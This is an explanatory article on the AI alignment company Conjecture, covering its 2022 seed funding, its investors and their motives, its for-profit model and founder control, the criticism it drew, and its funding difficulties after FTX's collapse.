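# Conjecture's 2022 seed funding: the investors, the for-profit model and what followed

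## The company and the money reported

Conjecture was a London company that researched AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it as a for-profit business, and in April 2022 they announced that prominent technology investors had backed it. Leahy, the chief executive, said in March 2026 that the project was coming to an end.

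Much early AI safety work ran on grants and donations. Conjecture instead raised seed funding, the first outside money a startup takes in, usually in exchange for shares. Seed funding extends a company's runway, the time it can operate on the cash it has, but issuing new shares dilutes the existing owners, reducing the percentage they hold. Conjecture named its investors but didn't announce how much it had raised. Others have since reported amounts from $10 million to more than $30 million.

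### The founders and the first research plan

Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 as a volunteer group to build large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and release them for anyone to use. *Our Story*, a history on Conjecture's website, credits the group with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and calls them the largest open-source language models of their time. Leahy had also been a machine learning engineer at the AI company Aleph Alpha, according to Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site.

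Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm with more than 30 staff that did core software development for Tezos, a blockchain network with its own currency, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. That anonymous post of June 2023, which is also the main source for the size of the funding, considered Alfour to have the most relevant experience of the three for scaling up an organisation. At Conjecture he became chief operating officer and Black became chief technology officer, according to Plural, a venture firm that lists the company among its investments.

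Conjecture (2022) set out its first research plan in its announcement of 8 April. The founders thought the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) would probably come from modern machine learning. They therefore wanted to study alignment on current kinds of model and to train some of those models themselves. They said they would do this "without pushing the capabilities frontier", meaning without making the most advanced AI more powerful.

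The theoretical part of the plan treated a model such as GPT as a simulator that can play out many different characters and processes in text, while other researchers pictured an agent with its own goals. Conjecture also planned to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, and wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its examples included locating and editing a fact inside a language model, and training a language model to label a network's internal parts. Staff would also map existing approaches to alignment and look for ideas that the field had abandoned too quickly. Adam Shimi, an early staff member who had been an independent researcher, would run an incubator for people with new theoretical approaches. Conjecture would keep its results private by default, because work on making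 models behave can also reveal ways to make them more capable.

Conjecture had no product in early 2022, and Leahy said in April that the company did not yet know what it would sell. Its investors were funding a team and a research direction. By late 2022 the company had moved to cognitive emulation, an effort to build AI systems whose reasoning is limited and humanlike enough to understand.

### When the company began

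*Our Story* dates the company's founding to March 2022, while the 2023 critique dates it to late 2021, with a team of four. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a copy of the company's entry in the UK register, shows that Conjecture Ltd (company number 13966466) was incorporated on 9 March 2022.

The earlier date is probably right for the project. Leahy answered questions on 9 and 10 April 2022 in adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. He told one reader that Conjecture had been "in the making" for close to a year, and that the founders had discussed it with alignment researchers and funding organisations during that time. In *Conjecture*, Leahy (2024) dated the beginning to when a group of seven gathered in a small London coworking space, which would be about February 2022. So the founders were planning and consulting during 2021, but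 they had a company only from March 2022.

Nobody could buy shares in Conjecture Ltd before 9 March 2022, but before then an investor could have promised money or paid it under an agreement to receive shares later.

### The announcement of April 2022

Conjecture gave its financing a single sentence on 8 April. It had "VC backing from, among others," seven people:

- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub
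- Daniel Gross, an investor and co-founder of a startup accelerator
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX

VC is short for venture capital, which is investment in young companies in exchange for shares. The term mostly refers to firms that invest other people's money, while a person who invests their own money in a young company is usually called an angel investor. All seven investors named here are individuals, but Conjecture used "VC" for all of them, so it is unclear from its wording who invested personally and who invested through a fund.

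The announcement doesn't give the amount raised, the company's valuation or the dates of the investments. It doesn't name the round either; the label "seed" comes from later listings. The statement "We have VC backing" would be true whether all seven named investors signed on the same day or one at a time over several months. The words "among others" show that the list of investors is incomplete. It omits Plural, where Ian Hogarth was the investor in charge of the Conjecture stake. Plural's page is undated, so the firm may have been one of the unnamed backers in April or may have invested later.

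Leahy came closest to giving a figure in the question session that weekend. He said the founders had not relied on charitable grantmakers because they wanted an "~8 digit investment" to get started as soon as possible, and such organisations were not generally interested in grants of that size. Eight digits means at least 10 million, presumably in dollars, but Leahy did not say how much they raised.

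### Ten million dollars, on whose word

The best-supported figure for Conjecture's 2022 funding is about $10 million. It comes from the 2023 critique, which says the money was raised "primarily via commercial investment". Elsewhere, the critique gives the figure as "at least $10M raised in their last round", which makes $10 million a minimum and ties it to one round instead of a year. The critics knew of no later rounds but thought there might have been some.

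The post needs to be read with some care because it is hostile and its writers withheld their names. They describe themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, a movement that funded much early AI safety work. They said they stayed anonymous because signing would be professionally unwise, and they told readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Some of their most serious allegations, about how Leahy and his company presented themselves to funders and government, rest on sources who asked for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check them.

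Conjecture saw a draft before publication. Its leadership called the document "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They also said that most of its content came from private discussions in August 2022 between Conjecture, the FTX Future Fund (a grantmaker connected to Bankman-Fried) and about 15 regrantors, people a foundation authorises to recommend or make grants from its money. They argued that either someone had leaked the material or one of the anonymous authors had taken part in the process.

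The authors denied this, saying that more than 90 percent of the post came from public information and their own impressions of Conjecture. They did remove numerical details of Conjecture's growth plans and a reference to one conversation about research priorities. They also made the tone more neutral, especially in the section on Leahy, and stated more clearly that he had publicly admitted errors in an early project. They kept the allegations of misrepresentation, which they said had not come from the August discussions.

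The dispute gives little reason to doubt the $10 million figure, which appears in a descriptive passage on the company's background. The authors had little reason to overstate or understate it, and if Conjecture was right about the leak, at least one of them may have seen its plans from the inside. Conjecture's published reply doesn't dispute the figure, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the reply addresses almost none of the other details either. The figure is a round number, but a credible estimate from people who were in a position to hear about the company's funding.

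### The larger figures

Company listings have higher totals, which differ from one another. Welcome to the Jungle shows two seed rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022. The February date is before the company legally existed, which is possible for the reasons already given but makes the entry less credible. The two entries could be separate investments or one investment recorded twice. Rocketlist's *Conjecture*, another jobs listing, has "$25M raised" and places the company at seed stage, but lists no dates or investors.

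The highest figure comes from EA Crux Project's *Conjecture*, a profile that reports a "Series A" (normally the first large round after the seed) of more than $30 million in 2023. The profile credits this figure to "TechCrunch Reports" without naming an article, and elsewhere gives the Series A as "over $10M". Its staff numbers also differ from Leahy's. It gives Conjecture about 15 researchers at the start in 2021 and 30 to 40 after the Series A, whereas Leahy wrote of growth from 7 people to 20 by February 2024. The $30 million figure is too poorly supported to repeat as fact.

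The company's accounts make the $25 million harder to dismiss. According to totals reproduced by Endole, Conjecture Ltd had liabilities of £376,000 at the end of 2024, down £20.76 million from a year earlier. It must therefore have owed about £21.1 million at the end of 2023, or some $27 million at the exchange rate of the time, against assets of £8.9 million. Those assets shrank by just £4.6 million during 2024, so the company could not have repaid most of the debt from its own resources. The creditors may have exchanged the debt for ownership or written it off, or somebody may have put in new money to repay it.

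Endole does not identify the creditors, but an obvious guess is the investors. Startups often raise early money through agreements that later convert into shares, and until then the accounts may list that money as a liability. If that happened here, investors had put in about $25 million by the end of 2023.

Two details do not fit neatly with this account. UK companies must report newly issued shares to the register within a month, but the ten most recent filings that Endole lists, from April 2023 to October 2025, include no such report. Endole also lists only one shareholder, although according to the 2023 critique, venture investors own around a third of the company. A parent company that took the investors' money and lent it to the London firm would explain both details, but this is speculation, since none of the sources cited here mentions a parent.

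Conjecture had probably received more than $10 million in outside money by the end of 2023, whoever its creditors were. Some of the £21.1 million may have been ordinary loans or unpaid bills, and a recorded liability can exceed the cash received. But £21.1 million is a lot for a firm of about 25 people to owe suppliers. The totals cover everything up to December 2023, so they cannot show that $25 million arrived in 2022, or that it came from the seven people in the announcement. The company's 2022 accounts, filed in November 2023, should narrow this down by showing how much of the debt already existed at the end of its first year.

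## The investors and their motives

None of the seven investors Conjecture named in April 2022 appears to have explained publicly why he invested. The founders spoke for them in the launch post, writing that Conjecture could choose investors who "support our mission (like our current investors)". The only backer known to have given a written reason is Ian Hogarth of the venture firm Plural, who was not on the April list. The evidence about the others consists of their jobs, other investments and connections to the founders, which can suggest how they heard of Conjecture but not what they hoped to gain.

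### The seven named in April

Of the investors, Arthur Breitman has the best-documented tie to a Conjecture founder. According to The Big Whale's *Arthur Breitman*, he started Tezos with his wife Kathleen and has sat since February 2021 on the council of the Tezos Foundation, which pays for work on the network. Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour founded Marigold in November 2020 to test and develop upgrades to the Tezos protocol, by the company's own account. The two men had worked on the same network for more than a year before Conjecture launched, so they very likely knew each other by then.

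Breitman may also have had a say over Marigold's income. In its March 2022 update, the Tezos Foundation (2022) said that experts review grant proposals under the supervision of a technical committee, and then either the executive committee or the council makes the final decision. The foundation had about $1.16 billion in assets at the time, and a company doing core development for Tezos was an obvious candidate for a grant. If Marigold received one, Breitman sat on a body with power over Alfour's business before he became Alfour's investor.

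Alfour does not seem to have left Tezos when he co-founded Conjecture. In July 2022, three months after the launch, the Tezos Foundation's website still introduced him as lead developer at Marigold. In June 2023, Conjecture's anonymous critics noticed that Marigold's website listed him as its chief executive, but were unsure whether the page was up to date. So Breitman was probably backing someone whose work he already knew and who was still working on Tezos part of the time. Breitman has not said whether that was why he invested, or whether he had views about alignment.

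Nat Friedman, who had recently left GitHub, is connected to Leahy and Black through EleutherAI, which they co-founded. He was among its funders when the volunteer group became a non-profit in early 2023, alongside companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Friedman had backed Conjecture by April 2022, about a year before that report. He may already have been giving to EleutherAI by then, or he may have come to it through Conjecture, since Leahy joined the new non-profit's board when he stepped down from running the group. EleutherAI's *Year Two Preface*, which announced the change, mentions donations and grants but names no donors.

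Friedman took some interest in alignment itself. *Consider applying to a 2-week alignment project with former GitHub CEO*, a short LessWrong post, shared his tweet about a project readers could apply to join. The LessWrong poster had no connection to the project and knew little about it, so the post is evidence of little more than Friedman's curiosity.

Daniel Gross often invests with Friedman. TIME's later profile *Nat Friedman* describes them as close collaborators who run a large cluster of AI chips and put hundreds of millions of dollars into rising AI companies, including Perplexity and ElevenLabs, neither of which is a safety company. If they invested the same way in 2022, Conjecture could have been one AI investment among many. But the profile describes a period after 2022, when far more money was going into AI, and doesn't show how they chose companies earlier.

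Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's director of AI when Conjecture launched, was the only professional AI researcher among the seven investors. Patrick and John Collison were running Stripe. Karpathy, the Collisons and Gross have no documented earlier connection to Conjecture's founders.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who was still running FTX, was the only one of the seven investors already known as a large funder of AI safety. Leahy's answers during the launch weekend suggest that Bankman-Fried's stake was not a donation in the form of an investment. In the question session run by adamShimi, Ethan Perez asked why Conjecture needed products at all when donors such as FTX had plenty of money for alignment. Leahy replied that the FTX Future Fund had not existed when Conjecture was starting out. He added that if FTX and Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, were to contract the company for $200 million a year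 of alignment work, its strategy would change. He evidently did not think Conjecture had FTX's charitable money yet. Since Bankman-Fried gave to AI safety, he could still have wanted his investment in it to do some good.

### Ian Hogarth and Plural

Hogarth is a British entrepreneur who set up Plural in 2021 with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the money-transfer company Wise, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. Plural briefly explained on its website why he backed Conjecture. He considered alignment a major unsolved problem that would require scientific breakthroughs. He also thought that, all else being equal, people would prefer to use safer and better-aligned models, so alignment would "likely become a key feature of advanced AI systems".

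Hogarth's argument is about both safety and money. If customers want aligned models, a company that knows how to align them has something valuable to sell, and research and profit need not compete. He did not say what Conjecture would sell or when. Venture firms write such pages partly to promote the companies they own, so his public statement may not give his whole reason for investing.

His other investments suggest an interest in AI well beyond alignment. By June 2023 he personally held stakes in Anthropic and Stability AI, which both build advanced models, in the AI security firm Lakera, and in Conjecture, where his stake was separate from Plural's. These holdings became public because he was appointed that month to chair the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur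 Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would divest personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or tools to make them safe.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, records that Hogarth sold his shares in Conjecture, Anthropic and Lakera at prices calculated as of June 2023, regardless of their value on the day of sale, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to profit personally from them.

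Plural did not have to sell its own stake. Hogarth agreed to take no part in the firm's decisions to buy or sell holdings in companies directly within the taskforce's scope, and the department counted Conjecture as one of them. He also could not keep a direct economic interest in such companies through Plural, except as a passive minority investor in a fund. The department did not record what Plural later did with its Conjecture stake.

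These rules help to date Plural's investment, since the firm's page is undated. Plural credits Hogarth with the investment, and he could not have taken part in the decision after mid-June 2023. The firm therefore almost certainly invested between Conjecture's first fundraising and mid-June 2023. One jobs listing mentions an October 2022 round, which would fit, but nothing connects Plural to it.

### What Leahy told investors

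Conjecture's critics believed that many of its backers had little interest in alignment, and that Leahy had told investors and charitable funders different things. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* cited an experienced AI safety researcher who remembered Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was AI safety. In the comments, the critics wrote that several sources had told them Conjecture pitched a significantly more product-focused plan to venture capitalists than to people in effective altruism. Some of these sources had spoken to venture capitalists, and others to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. The critics could not name the sources, and accepted that readers might reasonably discount the claim for that reason.

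The main challenge came from a commenter, Marius, who said he had no stake in defending Conjecture. He asked whether the critics had spoken to any of the investors. He had not, but he had asked current and former staff. His impression from them was that Leahy had been very direct about wanting to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Products were part of how the company meant to do that, and as far as Marius knew, every investor had understood this before investing. He also argued that ideology often plays a large part when people invest their own money. The investors he knew of, including some the critics had not listed, seemed to him fairly sympathetic to the mission by the standards of venture capital.

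Another commenter, Rohin, thought it sensible to assume by default that venture capitalists want profit. He saw no strong reason to believe Conjecture's staff over the critics, though he later called both positions reasonable.

The critics replied that they did not think these investors were unusually bad, but thought they would care first about Conjecture's profitability. They gave the example of Friedman, who they wrote had expressed scepticism about safety in a tweet and strongly advocated open source, the practice of releasing software for anyone to use and modify. His support for open source seemed at odds with Conjecture's policy of keeping research private by default.

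Friedman's support for open source is in tension with that policy, but it is consistent with Leahy and Black's earlier work at EleutherAI, which had publicly released a 20-billion-parameter model only two months before Conjecture's launch. The critics' claim that he was sceptical about safety is more significant, although he had advertised a two-week alignment project, so he was presumably not indifferent to the subject. Even if the critics read Friedman correctly, he was one of at least seven investors, and the only one whose views they discussed.

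The disagreement narrowed during the exchange. The critics clarified that they meant Leahy's pitch gave the impression of a company focused mainly on products. They were not accusing him of hiding his alignment plans from investors, which would hardly have been possible when he discussed them so openly. They also allowed that he might have been franker with some investors than with others. Marius conceded that different sources had contradicted each other and that he could not confidently tell who was right. The critics asked how close his sources had been to the negotiations, but he did not feel free to say.

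Both accounts could be true. An investor might have known that Leahy wanted to prevent human extinction and still have expected most of the staff to build products. The two sides may also have been describing different people, since Marius was talking about those who invested, while some of the critics' sources may have spoken to venture capitalists who turned Conjecture down. The company's plans could also have changed over time without anyone being misled. The seven named investors had committed by April 2022, when Conjecture did not yet know what it would sell, and the private discussions with EA regrantors took place that August.

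Neither side cited an investor's own account. The critics' sources were closer to the negotiations, if the critics described those sources accurately, but the only recollection they reported in detail concerns what Leahy intended to tell investors, not what he told them. Marius's sources had worked at the company but may not have heard the pitch. Much of what staff knew about the investors may have come from Leahy and the other founders, who had good reason to present the investors as sympathetic.

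Leahy's public statements are more favourable to him. When a reader asked in adamShimi's thread how soon the investors would expect a profit, Leahy answered that they cared more about progress than profitability, and that with AI moving so quickly they would gain little if the company already committed to one main product. In the comments under the launch post, he also said he had been very upfront with investors about never wanting to give up control. Any of them could have read these remarks and objected, so he would have been taking a risk if the remarks were false. But he was writing on a forum full of alignment researchers, and the critics say he played up safety to that audience.

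Conjecture probably emphasized different things to investors and EA funders, as most founders do when they raise money from two kinds of funder. This would count as misrepresentation only if it gave investors a false idea of how the company would spend its time and their money, and the published evidence does not establish that. Conjecture's leaders complained that the critics had obscured the private conversations too heavily for them to respond properly. They offered to publish the August 2022 discussions with regrantors if the other participants consented, and the critics encouraged them to share their plans. Those messages would show what EA funders heard, but comparing the two pitches would also require the presentations and emails sent to investors, which neither side offered.

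## The for-profit model and founder control

Conjecture's public plan was to sell shares, spend the money first on research and computing infrastructure, and later build products whose income would pay for more research. The founders said they could do this without racing to build the most capable AI or ever giving up control of the company. Leahy explained most of the details on the launch weekend, in adamShimi's question session and in comments under the launch post.

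### How products would pay for research

The launch post argued that a company with products could "scale investment quickly" while keeping as much freedom as possible to expand alignment research. In the question session, Leahy told Ethan Perez that charitable funders had set more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley's "laissez-faire" venture capitalists, which had surprised some of the team. Speed mattered to him because he thought AGI might be only a few years away. He said the founders might well have chosen another route if he had expected AGI later and investors had attached more conditions.

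In an interview later that year, he added that companies find it easier to hire and to sustain themselves over the long term. A profitable company can pay for its own growth instead of going back to donors when a grant runs out, as a charity must.

Leahy expected to spend the first few months on infrastructure and on Conjecture's own models. The company would then prototype several products and develop the ones customers liked. He had in mind subscription software, but the product could also have been paid access to Conjecture's models or a set of interpretability tools. In the interview he predicted that most of the products would be "relatively boring", such as a tool that makes a business process more efficient.

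To keep product work from taking time away from research, Conjecture planned to build its products on internal interfaces to its models, so that the product teams could work largely without the machine learning engineers. Chris_Leong, a reader, asked what percentages of staff would work on products and on safety. Leahy gave no percentages, but said he did not expect products to take people away from alignment. In June 2023 the anonymous critics estimated that about a third of the team was working on products, which would be seven or so people out of at least 22. By that estimate, products had become a sizeable part of the payroll before they earned much. The estimate doesn't show that research lost anyone, because some of these people may have been hired to work on products.

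If the products succeeded, Leahy wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to spend a billion dollars on many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment. He expected a shortage of talented people to be the main obstacle.

The founders also expected the business model to help before any profits arrived. In the launch post, they reasoned that a company that appeals to many investors can pick the ones who support its mission, and can therefore promise researchers the security to develop an idea over several years. This is the weakest step in the plan, because a company can pick its investors only while it is offered more money than it needs, and Conjecture was soon short of money. In the same 2022 interview, Leahy said he had people he wanted to hire, projects for them and managers to supervise them, but not the funding.

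### The founders' hold on the company

A reader of the launch post asked what the founders meant by "complete control", whether shareholders could sue if the company acted against their financial interests, and whether a few people would still control it if it went public. Leahy answered that the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board. They intended to keep both for as long as possible, "preferably indefinitely", even if Conjecture went public, which it had no plans to do. He said they had warned their investors of this.

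He did not address the question about lawsuits. UK law allows minority shareholders to go to court if the people running a company treat them unfairly, even if those people hold a majority of the votes. The warning that the founders would put the mission first would have helped Conjecture in such a case, because an investor who knew this would have struggled to claim later that it came as a surprise.

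In another comment, a founder wrote that he held the board's only seat and had a triple vote "as insurance" in case the company added more seats. This was almost certainly Leahy, who was answering the other questions about control and is listed in the UK register as the company's controller. His three votes would let him outvote two other directors, but he would tie with three and lose to four unless some of them were fellow founders who sided with him.

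Black had joined the board by April 2023, according to Endole, and resigned on 20 December that year. Endole now lists Leahy as the only officer and the only "person with significant control", a category that generally covers anyone with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. Founder control at Conjecture therefore seems to have mostly meant control by Leahy.

His triple vote depended on the founders' shareholding, because UK law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority. If the founders lost their majority of the votes, he could lose his board seat and the triple vote with it.

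All these arrangements protected the founders from investors, but some readers noticed at the time that they gave nobody else protection from the founders. A commenter called Chinese Room asked what would keep Conjecture working for humanity's benefit if it were the first to build an aligned AGI. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good intentions to one another, and that most attempts are "security theater". He could only point to his past conduct and pledge to remain in control. He did not reply to another commenter, Ofer, who asked whether this was a formal pledge, whether the other founders would make it too if their votes were needed for a majority, and whether Leahy could hand control to a person of his choice.

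Conjecture's secrecy rules added to Leahy's power. In July 2022 the company published a policy on infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. The policy kept projects separate, so staff might not know what colleagues were working on or even that a project existed. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* pointed out that this made Leahy the only person with access to everything. Employees would have had trouble telling whether the company was drifting from its mission. The critics also believed that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the policy at any time.

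### What a sale of shares does to control

The critics understood that the founders held most of the voting shares and that venture investors owned around a third of the company. The example below uses that third and hypothetical share sales to show how quickly new investment can weaken founder control.

If investors bought exactly a third of the company in a single round for $10 million, the best-supported figure for the 2022 funding, the company would be worth $30 million, including the new cash. The founders would own at most 66.7 percent, or less if employees had shares. If the company later raised another $10 million at the same $30 million valuation, it would issue new shares to a second group of investors, who would own 25 percent of a company now worth $40 million. Everyone else's percentage would shrink by a quarter, leaving the founders with at most 50 percent.

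The effect on their power depends on how many votes each share carries. The last column of the table shows the result if founders' shares carry ten votes each and investors' shares carry one, an arrangement Ofer mentioned in connection with Google's founders.

| Illustration | Founders' share of ownership | Founders' votes, one per share | Founders' votes, ten per founder share |
|---|---|---|---|
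| After the first round | 66.7% | 66.7% | 95.2% |
| After the second round | 50% | 50% | 90.9% |

Shareholders of a UK company change its articles of association (its internal rules) by special resolution, which needs at least 75 percent of the votes. With one vote per share, the founders in this example could not pass one alone after the first round, and the investors could block one if they voted together. The founders could still appoint and remove directors on their own, which takes more than half the votes, but only until the second round. If their shares carried ten votes each, the founders could keep 75 percent of the votes until their ownership fell to about 23 percent.

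Leahy's "supermajority" is consistent with either column. The word can mean two thirds or three quarters, and 66.7 percent meets the lower threshold. He may also have had far more than that in April 2022. The company's large debts at the end of 2023 suggest that the first investors bought agreements that convert into shares later. If so, they would have had no votes yet, and the founders' stakes would not have shrunk until the agreements converted.

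The articles of association should show whether the founders' shares carried extra votes. Endole lists articles filed on 10 January 2024, three weeks after Black left the board, and shareholder resolutions filed two days later, but it gives only their titles. If these were new articles, holders of at least 75 percent of the votes must have approved them. Leahy could have done so alone if he controlled that many votes; otherwise, some investors would have had to agree. The full text would still show only the rules as of 2024, whereas the promises date from 2022. If investors had instead bought shares in a parent company, its rules would matter more, and a foreign parent might not be subject to the 75 percent threshold.

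Extra votes for the founders would have made it much easier for Conjecture to grow on investors' money. Leahy told Perez that venture capital was the best way to reach a billion dollars quickly and keep "the most founder control". Those two aims conflict unless the company's value rises very quickly. To raise $1 billion by selling 25 percent of itself, a company has to be worth $4 billion after the sale.

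### Products and the pressure to compete

Voting control stops investors from ordering a company to pursue profit, but it doesn't oblige them to put in more money. The critics' main objection to the for-profit model was that Conjecture would need further funding and would have to show that it could become profitable to get it, because they doubted that its backers were interested in alignment.

They thought a successful product could cause trouble too. A competitor could copy it and build a better version on a more powerful model, such as those OpenAI rents out. Conjecture would then have to train equally powerful models itself, and so join the race it wanted to avoid, or rent them from the leading labs and help fund the race. Even if nobody copied it, a profitable product would encourage other investors to put money into AI.

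Leahy had anticipated part of this, telling Perez that competition over AI capabilities was "extremely steep and not in our interest". He thought existing models made so many products possible that dozens of companies could make large profits without getting in one another's way. Conjecture would compete on how quickly it could build and test ideas rather than on the strength of its models.

But in the same session, when Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment lab, Leahy said that Conjecture trained its own large models partly because models close to the state of the art would help it make better products. He also said that "keeping up with the pace" of AI progress would be more than enough for new products. A company that needs nearly the best models has to improve its own whenever the leaders improve theirs, and spend more every year to do so, even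 though it may never push the frontier forward. When Ofer asked about convincing other labs that Conjecture wasn't competing with them, Leahy admitted that he had no ready way to do it. He said he would change the website, which had introduced Conjecture as "an artificial general intelligence company".

Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, shows both the appeal and the weakness of his plan. The subscription service, released in early 2023, turns speech into text. Transcription is far from dangerous AI, so selling it was consistent with the promise not to advance capabilities. But without new capabilities, Verbalize gave customers little reason to choose Conjecture. The critics found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. It also had established competitors, including Otter and Fireflies. The critics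 did not think it had succeeded commercially by June 2023, but it had been out for only a few months.

The critics warned that Conjecture might eventually stop making progress on its products and turn to scaling up language models. Of the dangers they described, this was the most serious for the world and probably the least likely. A company of about 20 people with funding in the low tens of millions could not have kept up with OpenAI or Anthropic for long, and the critics considered its contribution to the AI race much smaller than Anthropic's. Renting a rival's models would have added very little to that rival's income.

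A more likely risk was that commercial work would crowd out the research. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand summary of Leahy's public statements, concludes from Leahy's 2026 retrospective that commercial competition and a lack of funding redirected Conjecture's research when the company turned to a product in 2025. Founder control did not protect against this, because the need for money could make the founders change course without anyone outvoting them.

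### A board outside the founders' control

The critics wanted Conjecture's founders to give up some of their power. They called the company's structure "notably worse" than that of OpenAI, which at the time ran its business through a capped-profit company. That company limited investors' returns, and a non-profit controlled it. Conjecture was an ordinary start-up, with no limit on returns and nobody with authority over the founders.

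They suggested a "springing" arrangement, which would take effect only if a set event occurred, such as signs that AGI was close or total investment exceeding a certain amount. Control of the voting shares would then pass to a board of outside advisers, while the founders and investors kept their financial stakes. The arrangement fit Leahy's wish to keep investors from taking over, since it gave them no new power, but it conflicted with his pledge to remain in control himself.

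An investment threshold would be easy to check, but people disagree widely about how close AGI is, and somebody would have to decide when it was close enough. The critics also envisaged a board of people Conjecture considered suitable, which would let the founders choose their own overseers. A board's legal powers may not be enough either. In November 2023, five months after the critics cited OpenAI as the better model, its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. Conjecture moved further from the proposal a month after Altman's return, when Black's resignation left Leahy as its sole director.

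Conjecture's leaders answered the wider argument about racing in a reply that the critics published with their post. They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "because they want to", not because the market and investors demanded it, and that AGI had always been the labs' aim. They argued that anyone who cared about slowing the race should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the labs trying to create it.

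That is a reasonable account of how the leading labs began, since DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build AGI before they had much to sell. But founders' ambitions and investors' demands can reinforce each other. The reply itself quoted a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. Since pitch decks are meant to raise money, Anthropic evidently expected investors to like the idea of winning a race.

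The critics asked what happens to a company whose founders do not want to race but need income. Conjecture's leaders didn't say how they would respond if a competitor with a stronger model copied their product, what they would do if investors would pay only for products, or who could stop the founders if they changed their minds. Conjecture's leaders could not have been expected to discuss the springing board, which the critics added as a specific example after the post came out, but the draft they saw had already raised the conflict between profit and safety. If labs race because their leaders want to, as Conjecture argued, then a company's safety depends heavily on what its leaders want, so outsiders have reason to ask for some check on them.

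## Funding after 2022 and the end of the project

In April 2022 Leahy said that charitable grantmakers were not generally interested in making grants as large as Conjecture needed. By August he was trying to raise money from them, and the company discussed its plans in a private Slack channel with the FTX Future Fund team and about 15 regrantors. Its leaders later described these conversations as "a deeper audit" than almost any other AI safety organisation had faced.

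In 2022, Conjecture's team also spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area getting to know researchers and grantmakers. According to the anonymous critics, three or four staff regularly worked from the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in the field. The company also hosted a party there for a couple of hundred people after an effective altruism conference.

### The round that fell short

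The critics wrote in June 2023 that Conjecture had tried to raise a "series B" from investors aligned with effective altruism (EA), so that it could become an alignment research organisation. They said the round "largely failed" and that the company then turned back to venture capital. Some EA funders gave money, but much less than Conjecture had first asked for. The critics named no funders or amounts. They may have used "series B" loosely, since the term normally means the second large round after the seed, and there is no reliable record of a first large round.

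In its reply to the critics, Conjecture confirmed when the August talks took place and who took part, but did not say how they ended. The company had been more open the previous November, when Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. They wrote that they had prioritized the established alignment funders, which took "much more time than expected" and kept senior staff from research. They had also spent a few months making their research easier for funders to follow, which slowed it down. They were grateful for the support but had concluded that alignment funders could not pay for ambitious growth. In hindsight, they thought they should have started on products earlier and put more effort into venture investors.

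Conjecture agreed with the critics that it had looked for EA money, found too little for its plans and turned to investors. It did not confirm that a particular funding round had failed.

The critics also believed that the company grew more slowly in 2023 mainly because it lacked money. They counted at least 22 people on the team by June 2023, up from four, but most had joined in 2022. The founders were still advertising more than nine jobs in November 2022, so they evidently hoped to keep growing. The company's accounts list 25 employees for 2023 and 21 for 2024, which fits the critics' explanation but doesn't prove it.

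Why EA funders held back is less clear. The critics thought that the research was weak and that Conjecture had hired too many people before finding a promising direction, which would make it harder to change course. They advised EA funders to give nothing more until the company had better results and stronger outside control. Marius, the commenter who had defended Conjecture's investors, objected that the company was deliberately trying risky ideas, most of which would fail. He argued that researchers would retreat to small, safe projects if funders judged such work by its early output.

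Rohin replied that funders still need some reason to expect a particular team to succeed. The critics added that promising researchers should have time to explore, but that $10 million and a team of 20 were at the high end of what they would support on speculation alone. Rohin's point is hard to answer, and the founders admitted in November 2022 that most of their work had not made meaningful progress on alignment. But when they spoke to the regrantors in August, the company was only five months old and had produced little work to judge it by.

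Conjecture's leaders had another explanation for their poor standing with the Bay Area's AI safety community. They had criticised people in effective altruism for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and believed this disagreement had led to attacks on their reputation. Neither side quoted a regrantor on why the money did not come, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

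FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same week. Conjecture lost one of the few donors rich enough to pay for a large expansion. In April, Leahy had named FTX and Open Philanthropy as the funders whose money could change the company's strategy.

FTX's collapse made fundraising harder, but Conjecture was already struggling. Its founders published their retrospective 12 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the difficulties they described went back months. They wrote that alignment funding was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", presumably meaning the collapse.

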